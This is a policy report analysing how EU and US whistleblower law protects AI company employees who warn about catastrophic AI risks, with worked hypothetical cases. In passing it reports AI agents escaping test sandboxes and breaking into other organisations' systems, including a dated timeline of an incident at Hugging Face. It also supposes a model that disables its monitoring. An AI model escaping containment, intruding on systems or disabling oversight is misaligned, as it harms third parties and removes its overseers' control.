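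The AI Act excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same model to the public and to an army, the Act still covers the public version, and an engineer can report a missing test. If the company builds a system only for the army, she usually can't rely on the Act, however dangerous the system is. The Whistleblower Directive's exception for classified information may also stop her.

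*Research before release.* Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the Code asks companies to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The two are compatible if a company plans to release the model, because it must finish its risk assessment first, but they conflict if something goes wrong in the laboratory when no release is planned.

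In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model escaped its isolated environment during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during security tests. Help Net Security says these are the incidents the EU wants to prevent. That may be the EU's aim, but it is less clear whether the law covers them. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. If the model is already on the market, an employee who learns that the company didn't report the breach has a good case. If the model is an unreleased prototype, the company can argue that Article 2(8) excludes the incident. The employee would then do better to rely on EU rules on network security or data protection, which the break-in may also have violated.

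If an engineer finds in June that nobody has run the weapons test, and the release is planned for October, the company still has four months to run it. A breach is *very likely* only once there is good evidence that the company will release the model untested, such as a launch schedule that leaves no time for the test.

A company could keep its most capable model internal and use it to design the next one. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk, and loss of control could start with an internal model as easily as with a public one. But Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the market. Recital 97 says that the duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but that models with systemic risk should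 always be subject to the relevant duties.

An employee could use that last sentence to argue that Article 55 covers the internal model. The company would answer that a recital can't extend an article. The recital at least makes it reasonable for her to believe that the Act applies, which may be all she needs, but it would still be a poor basis for calling a newspaper without legal advice.

### An engineer in California

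The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put general-purpose models on the EU market, so an American company can infringe it from California. AIWI says a Californian employee may use the AI Office's reporting channel but gets no EU protection against retaliation, because that protection is for people whose contracts are under EU law.

That rule of thumb is useful but slightly too strict. Under the EU's rules on cross-border contracts, an employee generally keeps the mandatory protections of the country where she habitually works, even if her contract specifies California law. An engineer who works in Berlin for an American company should therefore have German protection. She can also report what the parent company does in San Francisco, because the Directive covers breaches in other organisations that a person has contact with through work.

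Much of the relevant information is probably outside the EU, since many of the leading AI companies are American. A salesperson in such a company's Berlin office has European protection but may never see a safety test, while a colleague who runs the tests in San Francisco has to rely on American law.

### Reporting to the AI Office

The AI Office enforces Article 55, so it is the natural place to report a breach. Its reporting tool accepts reports in any official EU language and lets anonymous whistleblowers answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The whistleblower should hear within fourteen working days whether the AI Office is competent to deal with the matter, and the other deadlines Pingen reports are much the same as a national authority's. AIWI adds that three dedicated staff members receive all reports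 and need the whistleblower's consent to pass on anything that identifies her.

Under Article 6(4), a report to the AI Office gets the same protection as an external report. Because the wording of the failed-report condition is unclear, an engineer who may later want to go public should also send a copy to a national authority, even though that authority can't enforce Article 55.

The AI Office's reporting tool invites reports of breaches and of other activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee who believes that a fully compliant model could kill millions can therefore send her warning to the Office, which may well want to read it. But Article 6(4) protects only reports of breaches, so her main protection is anonymity, and if the company identifies her, she may have no protection under the Directive.

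According to the European Commission, a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. Their expertise should help the Office understand and judge a report about a dangerous model, although the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began.

AIWI surveyed insiders at leading AI companies in 2025 and concluded that they urgently needed a channel like this. One said that a dedicated channel "would be extremely valuable" if people could be certain that they were allowed to use it. Another thought it would make whistleblowing routine. These two anonymous quotations are the only results in AIWI's announcement, which gives neither the number of respondents nor how AIWI found them. People who worry about their employer are probably more likely to answer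 a whistleblowing group's questions, and AIWI had also advised the AI Office on the channel's policies. Coventry University's ethics board approved the questions for a survey that AIWI developed with the university, but that may be a different survey, and AIWI says it uses the results for its own strategy and research. The quotations show that at least two insiders were unsure where they could safely take a concern, but not how common that uncertainty is or whether either insider would trust the AI Office with a warning about a lawful but catastrophic risk.

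## Whether a catastrophic AI risk is imminent or manifest

An employee who has found a breach of the AI Act and wants to go straight to the press under the danger condition also needs reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may constitute an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". This wording fits a cracked hull or a contaminated meal better than it fits AI. A pandemic engineered with a model's help would be severe and irreversible, but experts disagree about how likely that is and when it could happen. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the test in American laws on dangers that break no rule is how serious and how likely the risk is. The Directive's test is how near or how obvious the danger is, and a small chance that millions of people will die at some unknown date may be neither near nor obvious.

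### Arguments for and against protection

The employee's lawyer would start with Article 15's example of a risk of irreversible damage. If such a risk is always enough, as the Commission seems to think, the employee avoids most of the difficulty of showing that the danger is imminent or manifest. The example helps little if the damage must also be imminent or manifest.

The lawyer would also rely on the word "may", which sets a low bar for how probable the danger must be but doesn't change how soon it must be expected. If a breach may kill people in 2036, the danger is possible, but the word "may" doesn't make it imminent.

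A whistleblower's belief only has to be reasonable, but it must be about the breach, so good reasons to fear advanced AI in general aren't enough.

Some AI risks are speculative and years away, as the company would argue, but others are not. AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, so that kind of harm is already real. That October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity and described biological weapons as a more serious risk for the future (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

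The company's better argument is that a wide reading of the exception would leave the general rule with little effect. Article 55 of the AI Act applies only to models with systemic risk, so if a possible catastrophe were enough, an employee could go public without first reporting to the AI Office whenever her company breached that article. This is a strong objection to the view that any risk of irreversible damage is enough, but a much weaker one if the breach itself must add to the danger, because some breaches would then not qualify. For example, a company that files an incident report two days late has probably breached Article 55, but the delay normally endangers nobody.

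### Near harm or a last chance to prevent it

"Imminent" could mean that the harm is near (the near-harm reading) or that the last chance to prevent it is near (the last-chance reading). For example, a cargo ship is about to leave on a month-long voyage with half the lifeboats it needs. If it sinks, it will probably be in the storms of the third week. The harm isn't near, but the last chance to prevent it is, because nobody can add lifeboats at sea.

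Suppose an engineer learns on 11 January 2027 that her company will release an AI model on 1 February without testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. She has good reason to worry because an earlier version gave usable instructions. Suppose also that a terrorist would need at least six months to turn such instructions into a weapon.

On the near-harm reading, the danger becomes imminent in August at the earliest, when a terrorist could be almost ready. It isn't imminent in January, or even on the day of the release. The engineer would have no way of knowing that a terrorist was almost ready.

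On the last-chance reading, whether the risk is imminent depends on how the company releases the model. If anyone can download the weights, 1 February is the last chance, because the company can't recall the copies. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can still switch it off in March, although it can't take back instructions the model has already given.

| Situation | Near-harm reading | Last-chance reading |
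| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloadable model, three weeks before release | Not imminent | Imminent |
| Model on the company's servers, three weeks before release | Not imminent | Doubtful |
| Agents are breaking into other companies' systems now | Imminent | Imminent |
| An employee expects a catastrophe within ten years but can't name an event that would make it unavoidable | Not imminent | Not imminent |

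The last-chance reading seems better. Article 15 refers to an imminent danger, not imminent harm, and the danger can begin on release day even if nobody dies until the autumn. An emergency, the article's other example, is usually a situation in which people have to act immediately, regardless of when the harm would occur. The near-harm reading would also protect the engineer only once her warning was almost useless.

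But in everyday speech, a person in imminent danger is about to get hurt. California's AI safety law, SB 53, seems to use the word in this way. According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, it separates incidents that pose an "imminent risk of death" from those in which a catastrophic risk has already materialised. An American statute doesn't determine how a European court should read the Directive, but it does show that the near-harm reading is natural. The last-chance reading is also very broad, because every product launch is the last chance to prevent something. A court that accepted it would probably want a definite event, such as a release date, and evidence that nobody could undo the harm afterwards.

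If the engineer told a national authority on 11 January, it would have until 11 April, 69 days after the release, to give her feedback. An authority can act much sooner, but the three weeks before the release look tight for the AI Office. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, almost four weeks after it gained the power to do so, and it can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. Those requests were broad inquiries, not a response to an emergency about one model, so they are weak evidence of how fast the Office could move. A judge who thinks the AI Office would be too slow is more likely to accept the last-chance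 reading.

### What an insider could have disclosed in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test case because OpenAI later published what its staff had known beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the May, June and August dates, and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) is the source for 20 July.

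| Date in 2026 | What people knew |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet during tests when they weren't allowed to |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 11 July | The break-in began that weekend |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible |
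| 21 July | OpenAI said so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI published the warning signs from May and June |

The AI Act would have been little use to an OpenAI employee at the time. Article 87 hadn't taken effect, and the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never put on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide for whistleblowers under the AI Act, think it is unclear whether the rules protect warnings about risks that come only from internal use. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). So suppose the same events happen in 2027 at a company in the EU, with a model already on the market.

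In late May, an employee could report that the safeguards around the agents had failed. If the company was testing how well the agents could hack, she might already have reasonable grounds to believe that outsiders were in danger. But her manager could stop the test within minutes, and telling him first would have almost no downside.

Her case for going public becomes much stronger on 27 June, because the people responsible have seen an alert and let the test continue. The break-in began 14 days later, but a regulator she told on 27 June would have had until 27 September to give feedback. Still, the danger was less clear at the time than it is in hindsight. The on-call staff thought the alert was tolerable, and OpenAI says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A court would have to judge her belief by what she knew on 27 June, not by the break-in that followed.

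Between 16 and 20 July there was probably little to reveal, because OpenAI hadn't yet connected its own investigation with the attack. It seems to have been unaware of the connection, rather than concealing it, for most of the ten-day delay that Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* treats as a story in itself. OpenAI went public within about a day of making the connection.

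In the five weeks after OpenAI (2026) named its models, the public knew about the break-in but not about the warning signs. On 24 July the company promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). An employee who leaked the May and June warnings on 1 August would have told the public something important. But if the company had already contained the agents and fixed the test environment, she probably wouldn't have met the danger condition, because she would have been exposing a past failure. Virkkunen said in November that such incidents were likely to recur (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). That is a general prediction, and the employee would need evidence that her own company's tests were still unsafe.

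### When experts disagree

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), AI governance researcher Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse writes that there is little scientific consensus on how hard it will be to keep very capable AI systems under control. She quotes the AI company Anthropic, which thinks the answer could be anywhere "from very easy to impossible". She adds that capabilities may improve in sudden jumps, so that risks emerge with little warning. This makes it hard to say whether a danger is near or far away.

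The disagreement continued in 2026, when some people in the AI industry said they couldn't entirely rule out human extinction and Virkkunen replied that such statements might be part of the marketing. Uuk's newsletter reports that in November three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that systemic risk had shifted dramatically that year. Neither side's statements show what experts in general think, because Virkkunen is a politician and the people who signed the letter want stricter enforcement. Both sides treat cyberattacks as a present danger and disagree mostly about graver risks and when they will arrive.

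This disagreement helps the employee show reasonable grounds, because a court can hardly call a belief unreasonable if many qualified people hold it after looking at the evidence. But it also makes the danger less manifest, because a danger isn't obvious if competent people know all the facts and still deny that it exists. An employee who warns about a disputed risk should therefore rely on imminence or irreversible damage if she can.

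A company can't show that a fear is unreasonable just by finding more experts who don't share it, because disagreement isn't evidence of safety. Suppose ten specialists see the same test results for an AI model. Seven put the chance that the model enables an attack within a year at 0.1%, and three put it at 5%. If they are equally credible, the average is 1.57%, so an attack that would kill a million people has an expected death toll of 15,700. A judge who considered only the majority's estimate would calculate 1,000.

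The most important factor is probably whether the experts disagree about the same thing the employee knows about. Outsiders who argue about AI in general haven't seen her company's test results. If those results show that the model gives working instructions for a weapon, she can have good grounds for her warning even if nobody knows when AI will become uncontrollable.

Managers' statements can help her too. If the chief executive has said publicly that the company's next model could kill millions of people, the company will find it awkward to argue in court that no reasonable employee could believe this. It could cite Virkkunen's remark about marketing in its defence, but it would then have to argue that its chief executive exaggerated.

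This section applies the danger condition to five cases. The verdicts are this report's own analysis, and a court could decide differently. In each case, the employee works in the EU, has a breach to report and publishes no more than necessary.

### A skipped weapons test

The engineer whose company will release its model on 1 February has a breach to report, even though the release is three weeks away. Under the Code of Practice, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for most tests. Only 15 remain, so the company is very likely to release the model without a proper test.

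Showing a danger is harder, because a missing test doesn't reveal whether the model is dangerous. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts in which between 70% and 86%, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that risk assessments before release would effectively reduce systemic risks. That supports her view that such tests matter, but it isn't evidence about this model.

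She would probably have protection if an earlier version had given usable instructions and the company planned to let people download the new one. If the earlier version had given no useful answers and the new one was only slightly more capable, she would probably lose. In that case, she should report to the AI Office and a national authority. In cases between these two, much depends on whether the court accepts the last-chance reading.

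The engineer who discovers the missing test two weeks after the release is in a slightly better position, because customers can already ask the model dangerous questions. But she also needs some evidence that the model would answer them. Worrying results from a colleague's informal check would probably be enough.

### A hidden break-in

Suppose an AI company discovers that its agents entered the systems of three other firms during a test, and it tells nobody. The agents still have access, and the firms don't know they need to change their passwords.

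This is the strongest of the five cases. The danger is imminent on either reading, and the company's own records make it manifest. A warning would also let the three firms protect themselves immediately. If the company has stopped the agents and cut off their access, the employee's position is much weaker, and she would have to show that stolen data or unsafe tests still endangered someone.

The law might not protect the most sensible warning, which is to phone the three firms privately. She wouldn't be reporting to her employer or an authority, and it isn't clear that she would be putting the information in the public domain. She would be safer telling a cybersecurity authority and asking it to alert the firms at once. If she goes to the press, she should leave out how the agents got in.

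### Badly protected weights

Koivula and Koch cite inadequate cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk as an example of a breach an employee could report. Suppose any contractor at the company can download the weights of a model that has already failed a weapons test. The damage from a theft would be irreversible. The danger is probably manifest because an insider can easily see the weakness, even though nobody knows if or when someone will steal the weights.

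The employee therefore has a good claim under the danger condition, but going public could make a theft more likely. Suppose the chance of a theft is 1% a month, or about 3% over the three months that an authority has to give feedback. Suppose also that a newspaper story would force the company to fix the problem within a week, but a thief would have a 10% chance of reading the story and carrying out the theft before the fix. Going public would then raise the risk from about 3% to about 10%.

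Article 15 doesn't expressly require her to compare these risks, but a judge might still ask whether someone who really believed in the danger would have publicized the weakness. She should report to the AI Office first and go to the press only if the weakness remains, and even then she shouldn't say where it is.

### A 10% chance of extinction

An engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years. Her company has also published a required document late, which is a breach. She gives an interview about both.

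The danger condition almost certainly doesn't protect her. The late document doesn't make extinction more likely, the harm isn't near on either reading, and well-informed people dispute it. This holds even if her estimate is right. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, it would be about 0.26% during a three-month wait, or about 21 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. But those deaths would count in favour of going public only if the interview could prevent some of them, and a general warning that many others have already given probably wouldn't.

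The engineer's case would be stronger if she had something more specific. Suppose the company plans to let a new model run most of its research from next month, has skipped the required assessment of whether people could still control it, and has seen the model disable its monitoring in tests. She could then leave out her 10% and point to a breach, evidence that the breach is dangerous, and a date. She could argue that next month may be the last chance to keep the model under control.

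She can also express her opinion without revealing anything confidential. If her employer dismissed her for that, she would have to rely on national law or Article 10 of the Convention.

### A danger the regulator knows about

A regulator can know about a problem for months while the public knows little. Commission officials say that OpenAI and Anthropic told them about the summer's incidents before the public knew (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission asked both companies for more information in October. In December it was planning formal proceedings that might not begin until January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

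Suppose an employee learns that the AI Office has been investigating a dangerous fault in her company's model for six weeks. Customers are still using the model, and nobody has warned them. The danger condition doesn't depend on what the regulator knows, and the danger can continue after an authority learns of it. The information isn't public, so she still has something to disclose.

But the company can use the regulator's silence as evidence. If specialists have seen all the records and left the model on the market, the employee has to explain why she thinks the danger is imminent or manifest. She has a good answer if the company withheld the worst test results from the AI Office, or if she doesn't know what the Office has seen. If she knows that it has seen everything and concluded that the risk is small, she probably lacks reasonable grounds unless she can point to a mistake.

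She should also send the authorities her own report. The failed-report condition applies only if "the person first reported", in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, so neither the company's notification nor a colleague's report starts the response period for her. Countries may let an authority close a repetitive report that adds nothing new, but only after the authority has concluded the earlier procedure. So while the investigation is open, her report should get its own answer. If no appropriate action follows in time, she can go public without proving that the danger is imminent or manifest.

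## American law and proposals to protect warnings about AI

An engineer in San Francisco who tests an AI model used in Paris depends on American law for protection if she wants to warn its users. Many of the people likely to notice a catastrophic risk first are in the same position, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53), the state's law on the most capable AI models, begins with the finding that California leads the world in AI innovation and research.

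The free speech guarantee in the American constitution restrains the government, not private employers, so the engineer has no equivalent of Article 10. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the remaining law as a patchwork. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Federal rules for private companies generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states other than New York protect only reports of illegal conduct.

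### Kokotajlo's shares and the right to warn

When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, he had already earned shares worth nearly $2 million. OpenAI wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, although he risked losing the shares, and the company backed down after the press reported on its agreements.

Such a promise can silence people more thoroughly than a confidentiality clause because it also covers opinions and facts that are already public. Laws against retaliation, including the Directive, may not help an employee who has not yet disclosed anything when the company demands the promise.

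In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient, they argued, because it concentrated on illegal activity and nobody yet regulated many of the risks they feared. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

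1. The company will not use agreements to forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will let staff raise concerns about risks with the public as well as with these bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
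4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that people should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go straight to the public.

The fourth principle resembles the Directive's failed-report condition, but it does not require a breach of law. It is stricter than the Directive in an emergency, because once an adequate process exists, the letter makes no exception for dangers too urgent to wait for it. The letter also does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate, and a company will usually consider its own process adequate.

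### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53, which California's governor approved in September 2025, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. That is ten times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The law forbids these companies from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain warnings, or from using contracts to prevent those warnings.

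SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes someone who tests models for biological risks, but it may not include an engineer who works on training speed and happens to see the test results. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before passing the bill, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under the state's general whistleblower law, but that law doesn't help them report a danger that breaks no rule.

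The covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. Either the company has violated the law's safety rules, or its activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A *catastrophic risk* has three elements:

- It is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
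- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

An engineer whose model passed every required test but still gives instructions for making a biological weapon could therefore qualify for protection, unless similar instructions are already publicly available. In Germany she would probably have no protection. But SB 53 does not cover some dangers that the Directive might. If a chatbot worsened the mental illness of 200 people and each of them was seriously injured on a different day, no single incident would reach the threshold. The break-in at Hugging Face was a cyberattack, but an employee who had foreseen it would have been protected only if she had reason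 to expect far more damage than it seems to have caused.

Under California law, a risk that might materialise in 2036 can count if it is foreseeable, material and specific enough, even if the danger is not imminent or manifest. An employee who would fail the Directive's danger condition might therefore succeed there.

But the law protects her only if she tells the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect disclosures to the press, even if the Attorney General ignores her report or lives are in immediate danger. Nor does it protect disclosures to the AI Office in Brussels, so a Californian who uses that office's reporting tool has to rely on staying anonymous.

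Her warning may never become public. The Attorney General can pass it to other American authorities, but SB 53 exempts employee reports from the state's public records law because they may contain information that threatens public safety. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information about the reports in an annual summary.

An employee who stays within these limits has fairly strong remedies. She must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, which the Directive does not require. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This is a demanding standard, and the Directive has no comparable one. A court deciding whether to order temporary relief must also consider whether her treatment would deter colleagues from speaking up.

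Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. In any case, SB 53's danger test would protect few warnings about child safety, because most don't involve a catastrophe as the law defines it.

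### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. His office says in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage people from telling the federal government what they know.

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report violations of federal law related to AI and security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology. They could also report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger threatened fewer than 50 people.

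Sayidali and colleagues consider this bill the strongest proposal before Congress. They note that federal whistleblower law has used the same standard for decades, and that courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe. But if Legal 500 describes the bill correctly, it covers a danger only if the company has also responded badly to it. An employee whose managers begin a serious investigation on the day she finds the problem may not yet have anything to report, however large the danger is.

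The bill doesn't protect disclosures to the press either. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a summary by a site that tracks legislation, lists the protected disclosures as those made inside the company or to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress. The law for government employees uses the same danger standard but can protect a leak to a journalist. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was taking marshals off certain flights during a hijacking alert.

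An employee who wins could get her job back and twice the pay she lost, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill also prevents companies from using agreements signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons introduced nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December.

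Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Democrats will control both chambers, and Bernie Sanders is likely to chair the Senate committee that has been considering the bill (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Democrats have promised action on AI, but they may not give this bill priority.

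*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes another bill, which would turn frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois into federal law. In November, the bill's Democratic author was revising it to override only weaker state laws. The final wording will determine whether the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 would survive.

| | Directive's danger condition | SB 53 | Federal bill |
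| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | In force through national laws | In force | Not passed |
| Who can use it | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and independent contractors |
| Is a breach of law necessary? | Yes | No, if there is a catastrophic danger | No, if the company fails to respond to a danger |
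| Required danger | May be imminent or manifest | Specific and substantial, from a catastrophic risk | Substantial and specific |
| Can she go to the press? | Yes | No | No |

The two systems therefore leave different warnings unprotected. A safety tester in San Francisco who discovers a lawful but catastrophic danger is protected if she tells the authorities, but not if she tells the press. A tester in Berlin can safely tell the press about a danger that is unlawful and imminent, but may lose her job if she reports a lawful one to anyone.

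### What companies promise

Companies can promise more than the law requires. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. This protects criticism but doesn't permit anyone to publish confidential test results. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 says its employees have whistleblower protections for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. It doesn't cover disclosures to the press or warnings about slower dangers.

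SB 53 now requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and to update them every month. The companies must also share the reports every quarter with their directors and officers, except anyone accused in them. Monthly updates are an improvement on the three months the Directive allows, but the process still doesn't take reports outside the company.

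A company can change its own policy, and employees may not be able to enforce it in court. OpenAI's retreat over Kokotajlo's agreement suggests that bad publicity can partly make up for these weaknesses. But it did so in this case because Kokotajlo was willing to risk nearly $2 million, which few employees will do.

### Dropping the need for a breach

European lawmakers could protect warnings about serious dangers whether or not anyone has broken a rule. This would help the engineer in Berlin, as well as people who worry about internal models or gaps in the AI Act. They could raise their actual concern without first having to find a missed deadline or a badly designed test.

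The main objection is that without a rule it is hard to define wrongdoing. A judge can check whether a company ran the required tests, but can't easily check whether the company or an employee has estimated a risk correctly. Employees might go public over ordinary scientific disagreements, and the false alarms would harm honest companies.

Requiring the danger to be substantial and specific partly addresses this concern. "This model gave working instructions in 37 of 400 tests" is a specific warning, unlike "AI could kill everyone". The long American experience with this standard is encouraging, but it comes from government employees, whose workplaces have fewer commercial secrets, so it is weak evidence of what would happen at an AI company.

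Trade secrets are a more serious problem when a company has not broken the law, because it may then have good reasons to keep its methods from competitors. William Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter, draws a useful distinction between trade secrets and merely confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defines trade secrets as information about how systems work that would help another organisation copy them and cost the company its advantage. Internal discussions, and safety measures that give no competitive advantage, are merely confidential. Under this distinction, an employee could publish the number of dangerous answers and the managers' reaction to it, but not the training method.

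The distinction won't always work, since a test result may reveal what a secret model can do. But most warnings don't need details that a competitor could use. It therefore seems worthwhile to drop the requirement of a breach, while requiring a specific danger and limiting what people may publish.

### Protecting disclosures that make a catastrophe less likely

A more radical rule would protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosing information will lower the chance of a catastrophe. It would not require a breach or a date by which the harm must occur. Unlike the danger condition, it would consider whether telling the public will help. For example, an employee who knows that any contractor can download a dangerous model's weights would not be protected for announcing this publicly if she could see that the announcement would make theft more likely.

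But the rule would be very hard to apply when the possible harm is enormous. In a population of eight billion, a leak that lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Almost any leak could satisfy the rule, because no court can tell whether it lowers the risk by one in a million or not at all.

In a large workforce, someone is also likely to believe, sincerely but wrongly, that a leak would prevent a catastrophe. The information will already be public by the time a court decides whether she had reasonable grounds.

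Reasonable people also disagree about what lowers the risk. One researcher may think that publishing her company's training methods would let outsiders find dangerous flaws, while another thinks it would help careless competitors catch up. The rule could protect the first researcher for publishing the methods, even though the second has equally good grounds for believing that publication endangers everyone. An employee who misjudges the risk of publishing hazardous information, such as instructions for a weapon, could cause the catastrophe she wanted to prevent.

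Defenders of the rule could reply that it should be limited rather than rejected. An employee might have to show evidence about her own company's systems, explain who would act on her story and how, and withhold anything that would help an attacker. The rule would then protect much the same people as a rule about specific dangers, but it would exclude some who can't explain how their warning would help. Requiring that explanation in every case seems too harsh, because many whistleblowers who are right about a danger fail to prevent it. It would work better as one factor for a judge to consider when the information itself is hazardous.

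### An expert body between the insider and the public

The independent organisation that *Right to Warn* proposes could receive evidence that is too dangerous or too technical for a newspaper. Its experts could read all 400 answers about biological weapons, check whether the instructions work, and publish only their conclusion. They could also compare reports from several employees at the same company, who may each know only part of what happened.

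The body could make public warnings more credible. If ten out of 100 warnings were right, and its experts endorsed 90% of the correct warnings and 10% of the mistaken ones, they would endorse nine of each. A journalist who knew only that a warning had been endorsed could give it a 50% chance of being right, compared with 10% before the endorsement. However, the experts would miss one real danger.

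Such a body could also be slow, and an insider who waits six months after handing over her evidence is no better off than if she had gone to a slow regulator. It could be too close to the companies whose experts and money it needs. Every extra person who handles a trade secret or instructions for making a weapon might also leak them.

Requiring the body to answer within 14 days would help with the delay. If the employee could then go public even if the body disagreed with her, it would advise the public but could not veto her disclosure. The danger condition would still cover emergencies in which 14 days is too long. Public funding and a ban on recent industry employees would make the body more independent, although the ban would also exclude some of the people who understand the models best.

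The law would first have to recognise the independent expert body. SB 53 doesn't list independent experts among the people an employee may tell, and under the Directive a private organisation isn't a competent authority. Using the AI Office's existing panel of experts would be quicker than setting up a new organisation. But the panel supports the Office, so it would be a poor choice for an employee whose complaint is that the Office did nothing.

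### Where to change the text

The EU could make most of these changes in the Directive, or it could amend only Article 87 of the AI Act. Lawmakers could extend that article to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers from general-purpose models, and state that for such reports the danger condition refers to the danger itself, not to a breach. This amendment would be easier to pass because it would not change the rules for workers in fields such as banking or food safety. But it would be hard to justify giving less protection to a chemist who discovers an equally serious danger.

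A broader revision of the Directive could also clarify whether a risk of irreversible damage is enough to justify going public, and whether an ignored report to the AI Office meets the failed-report condition. Both changes would help people under the existing rules and place little burden on companies that answer reports on time.

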